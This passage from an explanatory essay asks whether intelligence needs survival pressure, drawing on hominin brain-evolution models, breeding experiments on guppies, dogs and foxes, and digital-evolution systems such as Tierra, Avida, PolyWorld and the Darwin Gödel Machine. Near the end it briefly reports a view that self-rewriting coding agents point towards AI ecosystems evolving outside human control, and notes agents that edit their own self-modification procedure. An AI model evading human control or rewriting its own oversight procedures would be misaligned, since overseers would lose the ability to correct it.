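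Even in a hard environment, human-sized brains evolved in the model only when the returns to learning diminished slowly, so that a young female who already had some skill could still gain a good deal by learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have this effect, because a skilled person in a knowledgeable group still has plenty to learn. This would connect their account to that of Muthukrishna and colleagues. But González-Forero and Gardner's model does not include culture, only a curve of returns to learning that culture might produce, and McElreath rightly calls the connection speculative. The timing is at least promising, because the curve in the model has to change after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite analyses of stone tools that place the beginnings of cumulative culture in roughly the same period.

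The percentages deserve caution because nobody measured how ancient people spent their time. González-Forero and Gardner chose the mixture that best reproduced two numbers for each species, adult brain size and adult body size. The four shares had to add up to 100 percent, which left three numbers to adjust, so a close match was not a severe test. The better evidence is that some mixtures, such as one dominated by rivalry, could not be made to fit.

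### Growth as a by-product of fertility

The 2018 version could find only the end point of evolution. For the 2024 version, González-Forero used newer mathematics to follow the population as one mutation after another spread through it, so he could ask what selection was acting on along the way.

He attributed the growth to fertility. In the model, every female has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, whatever her brain size. The number of offspring she has depends only on how many of her ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, are nearly ready to do so. Selection therefore acts directly only on these follicles. The brain grew because mutations that enlarged it also tended to increase the number of follicles later in life. Early in the simulated expansion, for example, a larger brain at age 20 went with fewer follicles at age 6 but more at age 30. As the population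 evolved, females began to breed later and had higher fertility as adults.

The standard equation for this kind of correlated change comes from the geneticist Russell Lande:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the change in the average of each trait over one generation. The selection gradient β gives the strength of direct selection on each trait. The matrix G records how much inherited variation each trait has and how far the traits vary together. Suppose that the first trait is brain size and the second is follicle number, both in standardised units, and that

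G = (1, 0.5; 0.5, 1)

The ones mean that each trait has one unit of inherited variation, and the 0.5 means that animals with genes for larger brains also tend to have genes for more follicles. Now let selection act only on follicles, with a strength of 0.2, so that β = (0, 0.2). Then

change in brain size = (1 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.1

change in follicles = (0.5 × 0) + (1 × 0.2) = 0.2

Brain size rises by half as much as follicle number, although selection does not act on brain size directly. If that factor were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the brain would shrink by the same amount. Something similar happened in González-Forero's model when he gave the ancestors genes for small bodies and kept the human mixture of challenges. The correlation turned negative and the brain dwindled away.

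Lande's equation is only a guide to the model, which rests on a different theory. In the classic picture, fitness is a landscape that a population climbs. A correlation between traits bends the route, but if the landscape has a single summit, the population eventually reaches it. González-Forero's theory tracks bodily traits together with the genetic traits that produce them, and development ties the two so tightly that the population can move only along a narrow path. It stops at the highest point of the path, which may be well below the summit.

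Suppose, for example, that a bodily trait *x* depends on a genetic trait *y* by the rule *x* = 1 + *y*. The matrix is then (1, 1; 1, 1), and the two traits can change only together and by the same amount. If selection pushed *x* up and *y* down with equal force, the change in each would be 1 − 1 = 0. With the classic matrix above, the same pressures would move the traits apart. In González-Forero's theory, a change in how bodies develop can therefore change where evolution ends up, even if selection favors the same traits as before.

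### Is "by-product" the right word?

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compare the brain to a spandrel, a term that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture for evolutionary by-products. Brains are still useful in the model, which the term can obscure. A larger brain holds more skill, skill brings in more energy, and the extra energy can later go into follicles. Brain size and fertility become correlated largely because brains help females feed themselves.

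Whether a trait is under direct selection depends on how a model defines fitness, as Darwin's example of long-legged wolves shows. If fitness in the model depended only on the number of cubs, leg length would be under no direct selection either, but most biologists would still say that selection favoured long legs because they helped wolves catch prey. González-Forero accounts for this by distinguishing direct selection from "total" selection, which includes the effects a trait has through other traits. He calculates that total selection favoured larger brains early in the expansion.

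He replies that total selection mixes up what selection rewards with what development makes possible. In the model, moving from australopithecine to human conditions changes only what development makes possible. By the end of the expansion, slightly smaller brains would have increased fitness a little, but they did not evolve, because genes control the effort that goes into growth at each age and not brain size itself. The ordinary story about useful brains does not predict this. The final size is therefore partly an accident of development, though the expansion as a whole is harder to describe that way.

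González-Forero's model also ruled out direct selection on brain size from the start, because it assumed constant survival and a fertility that depends only on follicles. He and Gómez-Robles concede that this is perhaps trivial in hindsight. An earlier analysis concluded that direct selection on brain size must have driven the expansion, but it assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant. Neither result establishes what happened to real australopithecines, but the new one shows that a brain can reach human size without any direct selection for cleverness, which many biologists would have thought very unlikely.

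### Checking the model against fossils

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the simulated histories of six *Homo* species with the fossil record. To convert the model's steps into years, they assumed that each mutation takes 11,500 years to spread. The simulated history of *Homo sapiens* then fits the fossils fairly well, with the brain growing from early *Homo* size to modern size over about 2.8 million years. But part of the overall tripling in the model happens without evolution, because the simulated australopithecines' brains and bodies change as soon as they encounter human conditions, before any genes change.

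The simulation fits the other species less well. Simulated Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* reach their final brain sizes within about 1.1 million years of an early *Homo* starting point, much sooner than their fossils indicate. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles, while the known skulls range from about 500 to 800 cubic centimetres. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call this history unlikely and the one for *Homo ergaster* unrealistic. They attribute much of this to the sudden switch in conditions, which in nature would probably have been gradual.

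The model matches childhood brain growth better. In the model, larger-brained species take longer to reach adult brain size, from two or three years in *Homo habilis* to more than twelve in modern humans. Brain scans of living people show brain size peaking at around twelve. But González-Forero chose several of the model's parameters by hand to make the simulated growth curves roughly match real ones, so this agreement is less impressive than it looks.

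Outside evidence makes a genetic link between brains and fertility more believable. Genes associated with skull shape are more active in the female reproductive system, and many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testis. This evidence does not support the particular link in the model, which arises from how energy flows through a growing body, not from genes that are active in both organs.

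The most important next step is to compare the model with other models. A run of the 2018 version took about three days, and a run of the new one takes about four minutes, so researchers could now try hundreds of thousands of variations and discard those that fit badly, but nobody has done so yet. González-Forero says he has illustrated why the human brain could have evolved but has not established why it did.

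### What is left of "competition for survival"

In González-Forero's model, brains grow because females who are better at getting food leave more offspring. This differs from the common claim that competition for survival made us intelligent, because survival in the model is the same for everyone and contests play little part. Contests between individuals contribute nothing to the mixture that best fits humans, and contests between groups contribute only a tenth. Those contests also tend to make the brain smaller. The process is still natural selection, and it is even competition in the broad sense, since the population has limited resources and one lineage spreads at the expense of others.

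Staying alive may still have mattered. González-Forero held survival constant to keep the mathematics manageable, while Muthukrishna and colleagues assumed that knowledge prevents deaths. Because both models assume how intelligence affects survival, we can't use either one to estimate how many of our ancestors lived longer because they were clever. Presumably some did, since people who can find food in a bad year are less likely to starve.

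The role of sexual selection also remains open, because an all-female population can't show what males might have gained by impressing females or outwitting other males.

The broader claim that survival pressure produced human intelligence still holds, because the term also covers reproduction. The popular idea that intelligence evolved for competing with rivals has much weaker support. But the broader claim is only partly about intelligence. The only ability in González-Forero's model is skill at obtaining energy. González-Forero and Gardner calculate that an adult needs about 4 terabytes of this skill, while a rough estimate of the human neocortex's storage capacity is 600 terabytes. A model of foraging can account for the brain's weight without explaining why humans can learn algebra.

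## Animals bred by people

People have planned changes in other animals for thousands of years, although no one planned the growth of the human brain. A shepherd breeds from the dog that handles sheep best, and a farmer from the cows that give the most milk. Artificial selection, so called because people decide which individuals reproduce, is the closest thing in biology to a service goal.

Bred animals still live under survival pressure in the broad sense. Useful sheepdogs leave more descendants, just as long-legged wolves did in Darwin's example. We can therefore learn from breeding what happens to an animal's abilities when people decide what counts as success, but not whether intelligence needs survival pressure at all.

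### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the effect of their choices with a short formula:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the population average. The response, R, is the difference between the average of their offspring and that same population average. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that passes to the offspring. If inherited differences don't affect a trait, h² is 0 and selection doesn't change the trait's average, however strict the breeder is.

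The formula follows from how offspring resemble their parents. If we plot the offspring's trait values against the average of their two parents' values, the points scatter around a straight line with slope h². If a pair's average exceeds the population average by some amount, their offspring will exceed it by h² times that amount on average. Averaging over all the chosen pairs gives the formula.

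LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* illustrates it with an Illinois experiment on the oil in corn kernels. In 1897 the plants averaged 4.78 percent oil. The 24 that the breeders chose as parents averaged 5.2 percent, and their offspring averaged 5.1. So

S = 5.2 − 4.78 = 0.42

R = 5.1 − 4.78 = 0.32

h² = 0.32 / 0.42 ≈ 0.76

The offspring kept about three quarters of their parents' advantage. With the same heritability, parents 0.5 points above average should raise the next generation's average by 0.38 points. The breeders and their successors continued to select the oiliest corn for over a century, and by 2004 the average had reached 22.1 percent oil, well above the range of the original plants.

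The equation does not depend on who does the choosing. A predator that eats the least watchful fish creates a selection differential, just as a farmer does when choosing which animals to breed.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Most breeders want milk, wool or obedience, and any effect on intelligence is accidental. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, instead bred guppies, a small tropical fish, for brain size relative to body size. The fish descended from a wild population in Trinidad.

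The researchers could weigh a fish's brain only after killing it, so they first let each pair produce at least two clutches of young. They then compared each parent's brain with the weight expected for a fish of its length and added the two parents' differences. They started with three separate stocks of 75 pairs. In each stock, the offspring of the 15 pairs with the highest totals founded a large-brained line, and the offspring of the 15 with the lowest totals founded a small-brained one. The researchers killed every parent, whether or not they kept its young, so a long life gave no family an advantage.

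Brain size in guppies has a heritability of about 0.63. If the chosen parents have brains 10 percent above average for their length, the breeder's equation predicts offspring about 6 percent above average. After two generations, lines bred for large and small brains differed by 9 percent in brain size, with no difference in body size. By the fifth generation, they differed by 15.4 percent in brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons.

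For the learning test, the researchers placed a card with two symbols at one side of a female's tank and a card with four at the other, and put food only on the side with the number she was meant to learn. Later they showed the cards without food and noted which side she swam to first. Large-brained females did better. They also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, and *Large brains, short life* reports that they had shorter natural lifespans. Disadvantages like these would help to explain why wild guppies don't already have larger brains.

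Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that the test had shown better cognition. They suggested that the small-brained fish might not have been feeding during training, and so had no chance to learn, or that the large-brained fish might simply have liked the card with four symbols. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) that the fish had no other food during the experiment and all of them ate every day, which seems to answer the first objection. Their reply to the second, that untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant difference in preference, is weaker because it doesn't rule out a modest bias.

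Later experiments on the same breeding lines tested other abilities, with uneven results. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found in *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014) that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males. In *Brain size affects performance in a reversal-learning test* (2017), large-brained and small-brained females were equally good at learning which of two colours meant food, but the large-brained females did better when the experimenters swapped the colours.

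Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) took this further in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, testing 96 females through ten swaps in a row. The large-brained fish learned faster within each round. They also made more mistakes on the first try after a swap, which suggests they had a better memory of the colour that had just become wrong. An animal that learns that the rule keeps changing should need fewer tries each time, and some species do improve in this way. Both kinds of guppy instead got worse as the swaps went on. By the last day of the last round, the small-brained fish chose correctly 63 percent of the time and the large-brained fish 68 percent.

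Guppies with larger brains were no better at recognising companions. In *Individual recognition in guppies does not require large brains*, De Meester, Brimaud and colleagues (2025) let 48 fish choose between a tankmate of more than a year and a stranger. The fish preferred the tankmate regardless of brain size. When the researchers tried to train another 60 to associate a particular stranger with food, neither the large-brained nor the small-brained fish learned it. These results fit poorly with a simple version of the social brain hypothesis, since telling individuals apart is one of the most basic social skills.

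Breeding for a larger brain improved some kinds of learning but not others. Breeders did not choose the parents for their learning, so even here the improvement is a by-product, though a predictable one. Most of the evidence comes from six lines of fish and one group of collaborators, and results from independently bred lines would strengthen it, though Boussard and colleagues cite similar success at a single reversal in mice bred for large brains.

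### Would a predator have chosen the same fish?

The guppies also let researchers compare artificial selection with natural selection. For *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues built six artificial streams and stocked each with 800 guppies, half large-brained and half small-brained. After several weeks they added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies in the wild, and counted the survivors every week.

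Large-brained females survived 13.5 percent longer on average than small-brained females. Thirteen weeks after the predator arrived, about 50 percent of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 44 percent of the small-brained ones. Brain size made no difference to survival among males. The researchers suggest that large-brained males lose any benefit because they are also more colourful and so easier to see. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which is risky. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015) reports that large-brained females spent less time doing this, which may help explain why they survived longer.

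The stream experiment measured survival, but fitness also depends on reproduction, and large-brained females have fewer young. The researchers also fed the fish generously, which hid much of the disadvantage of a large brain's energy use. Predation may favour larger brains, but not enough to outweigh these disadvantages.

Tests on guppies not bred for brain size are harder to interpret. Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022), in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, let a cichlid eat most of the fish in a tank and compared the survivors with fish that could see and smell the predator from behind a barrier. Compared with the protected fish, survivors had larger brains for their body size among large females but smaller brains among small females, and males showed no effect. Mitchell, Vega-Trejo and Kotrschal (2020), in *Experimental translocations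 to low predation lead to non-parallel increases*, studied guppies that had lived for eight or nine years in four streams with fewer predators than their home stream. Their relative brain size had increased, though not equally in every stream, whereas we would expect a decrease if danger were the main thing favouring large brains.

### What breeding for use did to dogs

Dogs are the oldest domestic animal, and people have bred them for hunting, herding, guarding and companionship. Their brains became smaller than those of wolves during domestication. According to *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog*, the usual explanation is relaxed selection. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal that gets food, mates and protection with human help benefits less from it, so selection no longer maintains as much of it.

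Inheritance clearly plays a part in brain size. *The Australian dingo* reports a study by Weidemann of wolves, domestic dogs and crosses between wolves and poodles. The wolves' brains were 29.8 percent heavier than the poodles', and the brains of the first generation of crosses were about 16 percent lighter than the wolves'. Brain weights varied more widely in the next generation, and roughly 30 percent of those animals had brains like those of a pure wolf or poodle. Poodles are smaller than most wolves, which may account for some of the gap. Mammals that go feral also keep smaller brains than their wild relatives, so having to find their own food again does not quickly restore the brain size lost through domestication.

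According to the comparison across the dog family, the dog's reduction in brain size is not unique, so dependence on people is probably not the only thing that shrinks canid brains. Modern breeds are also poor stand-ins for the first dogs, because much of what distinguishes them may be recent.

In recent times, people breeding dogs for flat faces have accidentally rearranged the dogs' brains too. Roberts, McGreevy and Valenzuela (2010), in *Human Induced Rotation and Reorganization of the Brain of Domestic Dogs*, scanned 13 dogs with skulls of different shapes. The shorter the skull for its width, the more the brain had tilted forward and the lower the region for smell had moved. The scans don't show whether these dogs think differently or have a different sense of smell.

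Dogs are known particularly for understanding people. In the standard test, an experimenter hides food in one of two containers and points to it. In the harder version, the experimenter's finger stays more than half a metre from the container, and the experimenter lowers the arm before the animal may choose. Brian Hare and colleagues reported in 2002 that dogs were better than chimpanzees at using such signals. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* notes that dogs already do better than wolves at three months old, which suggests that the difference is at least partly inherited. Hare and Michael Tomasello proposed that domestication had selected for sensitivity to human signals. *In what sense are dogs special?* calls this idea a major reason for the large amount of research on the subject.

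But wolves may fail the pointing test for reasons that have little to do with understanding. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi, Győri and colleagues, 2009) compared dogs and wolves of different ages. The wolves took longer to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more with their handler, and wolf pups also bit the handler more. An animal that won't look at the experimenter can't follow her pointing, however intelligent it is. Breeding may have changed dogs' temperament first, and the skill may have followed.

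Experience also affects whether animals can use human signals. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* points out that wolves raised with a lot of human contact can use them, as can some dolphins and seals that have worked with people for years, and concludes that a history of domestication isn't necessary. *Free-ranging dogs show age related plasticity* finds that street dogs' response to pointing changes with age. Most likely, dogs inherit a readiness to attend to people and learn the rest, while wolves need far more contact to develop the same ability.

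Wolves often do better than dogs at solving problems without help. *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves* describes a suspected trade-off in which dogs gained social skills but lost some ability to solve problems alone and to understand their physical surroundings. That would fit the idea of relaxed selection, since a dog has less need to work out how a latch opens if its owner opens the door.

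However, the tests can exaggerate the loss. A dog that stops pushing at a closed box and looks round for a person fails, even if it could have opened the box with more effort. At home, this usually works. If intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many environments, dogs have become worse at it in environments without people but better in those with them, and a laboratory test that forbids help measures only the loss.

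Not all other domestic animals follow the dog's pattern. *Man's Underground Best Friend* found dog-like social skills in domestic ferrets but not in their wild relatives. In goats, neither domestication nor the purpose of breeding affected how the animals used social or physical clues (*Domestication and breeding objective did not shape the interpretation of physical and social cues in goats*). A goat bred for milk has no particular reason to become good at reading gestures, but the domestic goats were no worse at using physical clues either, so breeding for use does not automatically make an animal duller.

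### Foxes bred only for tameness

It is hard to say what caused any of this in dogs, because nobody recorded how people chose them over thousands of years. The Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev avoided this problem by starting with another species. In 1959 he began to breed silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox that farmers kept for fur, selecting them only for friendliness towards people. According to *Human Social Evolution*, his team observed how each fox reacted to a gloved hand and bred from roughly the tamest 10 percent of each generation. After several generations the foxes sought out human contact instead of fearing or attacking people.

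In 2005, Hare and colleagues found that kits from this population followed human gestures to hidden food, although Belyaev's team had never selected for that skill. It seems to be a by-product of the foxes' reduced fear of people. Wild canids presumably already have some ability to read other animals' behaviour, and a fox that no longer fears people can use that ability on them. The wolves that would not look at their experimenter fit this explanation well.

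*Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution* reports that domesticated foxes and dogs do better than their wild counterparts on problems where the clue comes from a person's gaze, gesture or command, but not on similar problems with no social element. Selection for tameness made the foxes better at dealing with people, but apparently not at solving problems in general.

Researchers disagree about how wild the first foxes in Belyaev's experiment were. *Human Social Evolution* states that their ancestors had lived in captivity for about 50 years, but that most of them still met people with fear or aggression. *Being a Dog* traces them to Canadian farm stock that breeders had selected for docility over more than 50 generations. If that is right, Belyaev completed a domestication that others had begun, and his experiment is weak evidence of how quickly people could tame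 a wild fox. This history matters less for the gesture results, because as long as the comparison foxes came from the same farm stock, their shared past can't explain why one group followed a pointing hand better than the other.

Many biologists have treated the floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats that appeared along with tameness as by-products of selection for calm behaviour. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes them instead to disturbed reproduction. It also shows that people use the word "tame" loosely, to mean less fear, less aggression, a weaker response to stress in general, or more interest in company. These traits need not change together. Belyaev's foxes showed several of them at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them made the foxes attentive to people.

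### What the breeders began with

Belyaev's foxes could already learn, remember and hunt before anyone selected them for tameness. The guppies bred for brain size had ancestors from a river full of predators, and the first dogs inherited the brains of wolves. Selection by people has made animals' brains larger or smaller and changed what the animals pay attention to, but no breeder has ever bred the ability to learn into animals that lacked it.

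Breeding has also left the older motives largely in place. A guide dog still eats when it is hungry and pulls away from pain, which limits domestication as a model for controlling AI. Breeders had little reason to remove these motives, because an animal that does not feed itself or avoid injury is of little use to its owner. The corn breeders could raise oil content far beyond its natural range because a plant does not have to look after itself the way a dog does.

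## Digital organisms with and without a designer's tests

Breeders work with animals that can already learn, but researchers can use digital organisms to watch an ability appear where there was none. Digital organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves. Each program reads its own instructions one at a time and writes them into free memory. The finished copy then runs as a separate program. Copying errors occur occasionally, and the programs compete for limited memory and for the processor time they need to carry out their instructions.

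A population of digital organisms meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and a program's fitness is the rate at which it produces working copies. Researchers can let the programs compete on copying alone, or they can add a test, such as a problem that earns extra processor time for any program that solves it.

### Tierra, where only copying counts

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a digital world without a designer's tests. Its memory holds 60,000 instructions, and Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that he had written by hand. The program can only copy itself. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length from those positions, reserves a block of memory of that length, copies itself into the block and starts the copy running. Tierra gives every program a short turn on the processor,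 and when memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts to remove programs. It generally removes older programs first, but it removes programs sooner if they make many errors.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One kind arose when an error changed a single bit in a marker halfway through the program, making it match the marker for the program's end. The program then measured its length as 45 instead of 80 and passed on only its first 45 instructions, which did not include the copying routine. The shortened offspring could not copy itself, but Tierra allows programs to run, though not overwrite, code in a neighbour's memory, so it could use the copying routine of any full-length program nearby.

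An arms race followed, in which 79-instruction programs evolved resistance to the parasites and 51-instruction parasites then evolved that could get round it. Ray also found 80-instruction "hyper-parasites". When a parasite ran their copying routine, they took over its processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. The next programs to evolve had 61 instructions and could copy themselves only beside others of their kind. "Cheaters" of 27 instructions then evolved, settled between them and captured their processor time. Ray had not programmed any of these relationships.

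The programs also became shorter. If every program gets an equal share of processor time, a short one has an advantage because it has less to copy. In a later version of Tierra, which Ray describes in *Complex Structures* (1995), an 82-instruction program evolved into a 23-instruction one within 400 generations. Separate runs levelled off at 43, 35, 26, 24 and 23 instructions, and running them longer produced no significant further change.

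Some of the longer survivors were more intricate than the shortest ones. The original program copied one instruction, checked whether it had finished, jumped back and repeated. In the 43-instruction program, evolution had improved the design, but only of the copying routine, which copied three instructions before each check. Programmers call this unrolling the loop. The program needed 3.33 processor cycles per instruction copied, compared with about 5 for the 23-instruction programs and 8.39 for the original.

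Every advance that Ray describes either made copying more efficient or exploited another program's copying. The programs did not evolve to solve a growing range of problems, and Tierra gave them few to solve. Ray argues that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection", because freely evolving programs find ways to exploit one another that no designer would think of. The parasites are good evidence for this. But he also quotes Peter Cariani, who studied how new functions emerge in machines, warning that such devices "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes" because what counts as success for them may differ from what we want.

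### Avida, where logic earns processor time

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, they added a way for digital organisms to earn extra processor time by performing computational tasks that the researchers define. In the magazine feature *Digital Evolution*, Adami said that Tierra had been "a proof of concept", but that he wanted an experimental system like the bacteria with which the biologist Richard Lenski studied evolution. Lenski later joined the work.

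Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, asked whether random mutation and selection could build a complicated ability from nothing. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, of which 15 were needed for copying and 35 were blanks. When a program reproduced, its offspring killed and replaced either a neighbouring program or the parent.

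The researchers offered rewards for nine logic functions. Each function turns one or two strings of 32 zeros and ones into another string. The only logic instruction in Avida's language is NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs have a 1 and 1 everywhere else. A program can build the other functions by combining NANDs with instructions that move the strings around.

EQU, short for "equals", is the hardest of the nine. It gives 1 wherever the two inputs match and 0 wherever they differ. With strings of only four digits, it would work like this:

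| | |
|---|---|
| First input | 1100 |
| Second input | 1010 |
| NAND | 0111 |
| EQU | 1001 |

A program needs at least five NANDs to perform EQU, more than for any other function on the list, and it gets no reward for EQU if any of the 32 digits is wrong. The reward for a function multiplies the program's supply of processor time by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of NANDs the function requires. The easiest functions double the supply, and EQU multiplies it by 32. The multipliers for different functions are multiplied together, so a program that performs all nine receives about 33 million times as much processor time as an equally long program that performs none.

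Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations with rewards for all nine functions, each for about 16,000 generations of the original program. EQU evolved in 23 of them. In another 50 populations they rewarded only EQU, and it did not evolve in any. The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more programs, about 21 million different ones each on average, compared with 12 million in the populations that received every reward, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster.

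### Why the intermediate rewards mattered

A rough calculation shows why rewarding only the final result failed. When an Avida program copies itself, each instruction has a 0.25 percent chance of changing into one of 25 others, so the chance of one particular change is 1 in 10,000. Lenski and colleagues estimate that 16 mutations could in principle turn the original program into one that performs EQU. The chance of 16 particular changes all occurring in one copy is 1 in 10⁶⁴. But if each change is useful by itself, the population can acquire them one at a time. Among 3,600 programs, a particular change should occur about once every three generations, and selection can then spread it before the next one occurs.

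The real odds of reaching EQU without help are much better than 1 in 10⁶⁴, because many different programs perform it and harmless mutations can accumulate without being rewarded. But the odds were still too low for any of the 50 populations to reach it.

No particular intermediate step was essential. Lenski and colleagues also tested all 36 arrangements in which one or two of the simpler functions earned no reward, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every arrangement, and in 124 of the 360 populations (34 percent). When every function earned a reward, it evolved in 46 percent of populations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

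The researchers followed one successful population step by step. The first program in it that could perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for the function. It also used 22 of those 35 for simpler functions, so most of the instructions behind EQU had already been useful for something else. The mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. A search that rejected every harmful mutation would therefore have missed this route to EQU.

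Lenski and colleagues arguably made success likely by choosing a function that can be built from simpler, rewarded ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such intermediate steps. Darwin also argued that an eye must evolve through stages that are each useful. In nature, nobody arranges these stages, so a complex ability evolves only where the environment happens to make the simpler versions worthwhile.

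Avida combines survival pressure with designed goals. Its designers decide which calculations earn processor time, but they don't choose which programs reproduce. The programs still copy themselves and replace their neighbours, so they remain under survival pressure. The experiment shows that a designer can direct this pressure towards a skill with no other connection to survival, but not that a skill can evolve without it. The difference between 23 successes and none can't be explained by whether people or nature did the selecting, because both sets of populations competed to copy themselves under rules that people had written.

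EQU is a long way from intelligence, since a program that performs it applies the same rule to every input and learns nothing. Other Avida programs evolved more flexible behaviour, including a way of counting their own steps. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* calls this a complete surprise because nobody had designed the experiment to require a measure of distance. Ray was too pessimistic about artificial tests, at least if he meant that worlds with a designer's rewards produce only what the designer had in mind.

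### PolyWorld and the comparison with chance

Programs in Tierra and Avida have no brains, so they can't show whether survival pressure favours more complex brains. The computer scientist Larry Yaeger introduced PolyWorld in 1994, a simulated landscape where small artificial neural networks control the agents. The agents compete for resources and reproduce, and no designer scores their behaviour.

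Yaeger and Sporns (2006), in *Evolution of Neural Structure and Complexity in a Computational Ecology*, found a statistically significant rise in the complexity of the agents' neural activity. Their measure is low if the neurons all act independently or all do the same thing. It is high if different parts of the network do different things but still affect one another, which is roughly what we expect of a brain that combines several kinds of information.

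A rise in complexity does not prove that selection favoured it. If a population starts near the lowest possible complexity, random changes can raise its complexity much more than they can lower it, so the average rises even if complexity is useless. Biologists call this a passive trend, as opposed to a driven trend, in which selection favours the increase. Miconi (2008) argues in *Evolution and Complexity* that the general growth of complexity in evolution is best understood as passive.

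*Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) isolates the effect of natural selection by running PolyWorld with selection switched on and then off. During the first run, the computer records every birth and death. In the second, births and deaths happen at the same moments, but chance decides which agents reproduce or die, as *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function* (2010) explains. The level of genetic variation stays the same, but a better brain no longer gives an agent any advantage.

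The comparison showed that selection can drive complexity upwards. But under survival selection, complexity rose and then levelled off, apparently because selection held it roughly steady once the agents' brains were good enough for their world.

In later PolyWorld experiments, neural complexity was associated with better-adapted behaviour when natural selection had produced it, but not when it had grown by chance or when a program had selected the networks directly for complexity. This is one of the few comparisons of survival with a designer's objective in the same world, and survival did better. The designer's objective was a poor one, though, because it rewarded complexity, which useful brains often have, rather than useful behaviour.

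### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Recent work has returned to evolving programs, but now uses language models to write the changes. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a program change itself and then tested the result instead of requiring a proof.

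Their system evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any agent in the archive. The parent examines the record of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent then takes a coding test and enters the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

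People supplied the tests. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the agents' best score rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The evolved agents could edit files more precisely. They also tried a problem several times and used a language model to choose the best answer.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice as much as the original agent. An agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 percent compared with the original's 20. When the researchers replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5 percent. The improvement therefore did not depend only on peculiarities of the first model.

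The Darwin Gödel Machine had a graded reward, like Avida's. A benchmark contains many separate problems, so an agent can score higher than its parent by solving just a few more. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents, but they stayed in the archive and better agents later descended from them. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvements harder. Progress also slowed when they used the original agent to make all the changes.

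Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who study evolution and AI, cite the system as a step towards AI ecosystems that evolve outside human control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people set the benchmarks and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. He compares this to breeding corn. He is right about the selection, but the system also applies a small survival test by discarding agents that can no longer edit code.

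The language model never changed. It had learned to program before the first round, so 80 new agents were enough, whereas Avida's populations went through millions of programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a service goal can improve how a system uses abilities it already has, much as breeders improved how sheepdogs use brains inherited from wolves. It provides little evidence about where those abilities come from.

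Newer systems relax some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants instead of its own score alone, an idea close to biological fitness. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change the procedure that picks parents and manages the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit its own self-modification procedure.

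### Programs that fight in Core War

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, also used a language model to write the changes, but made survival the test. They chose Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a memory of about 8,000 cells and try to make one another crash, and the last one running wins. A warrior can stop an opponent by placing an instruction in its path, search the memory for enemies, or make many copies of itself.

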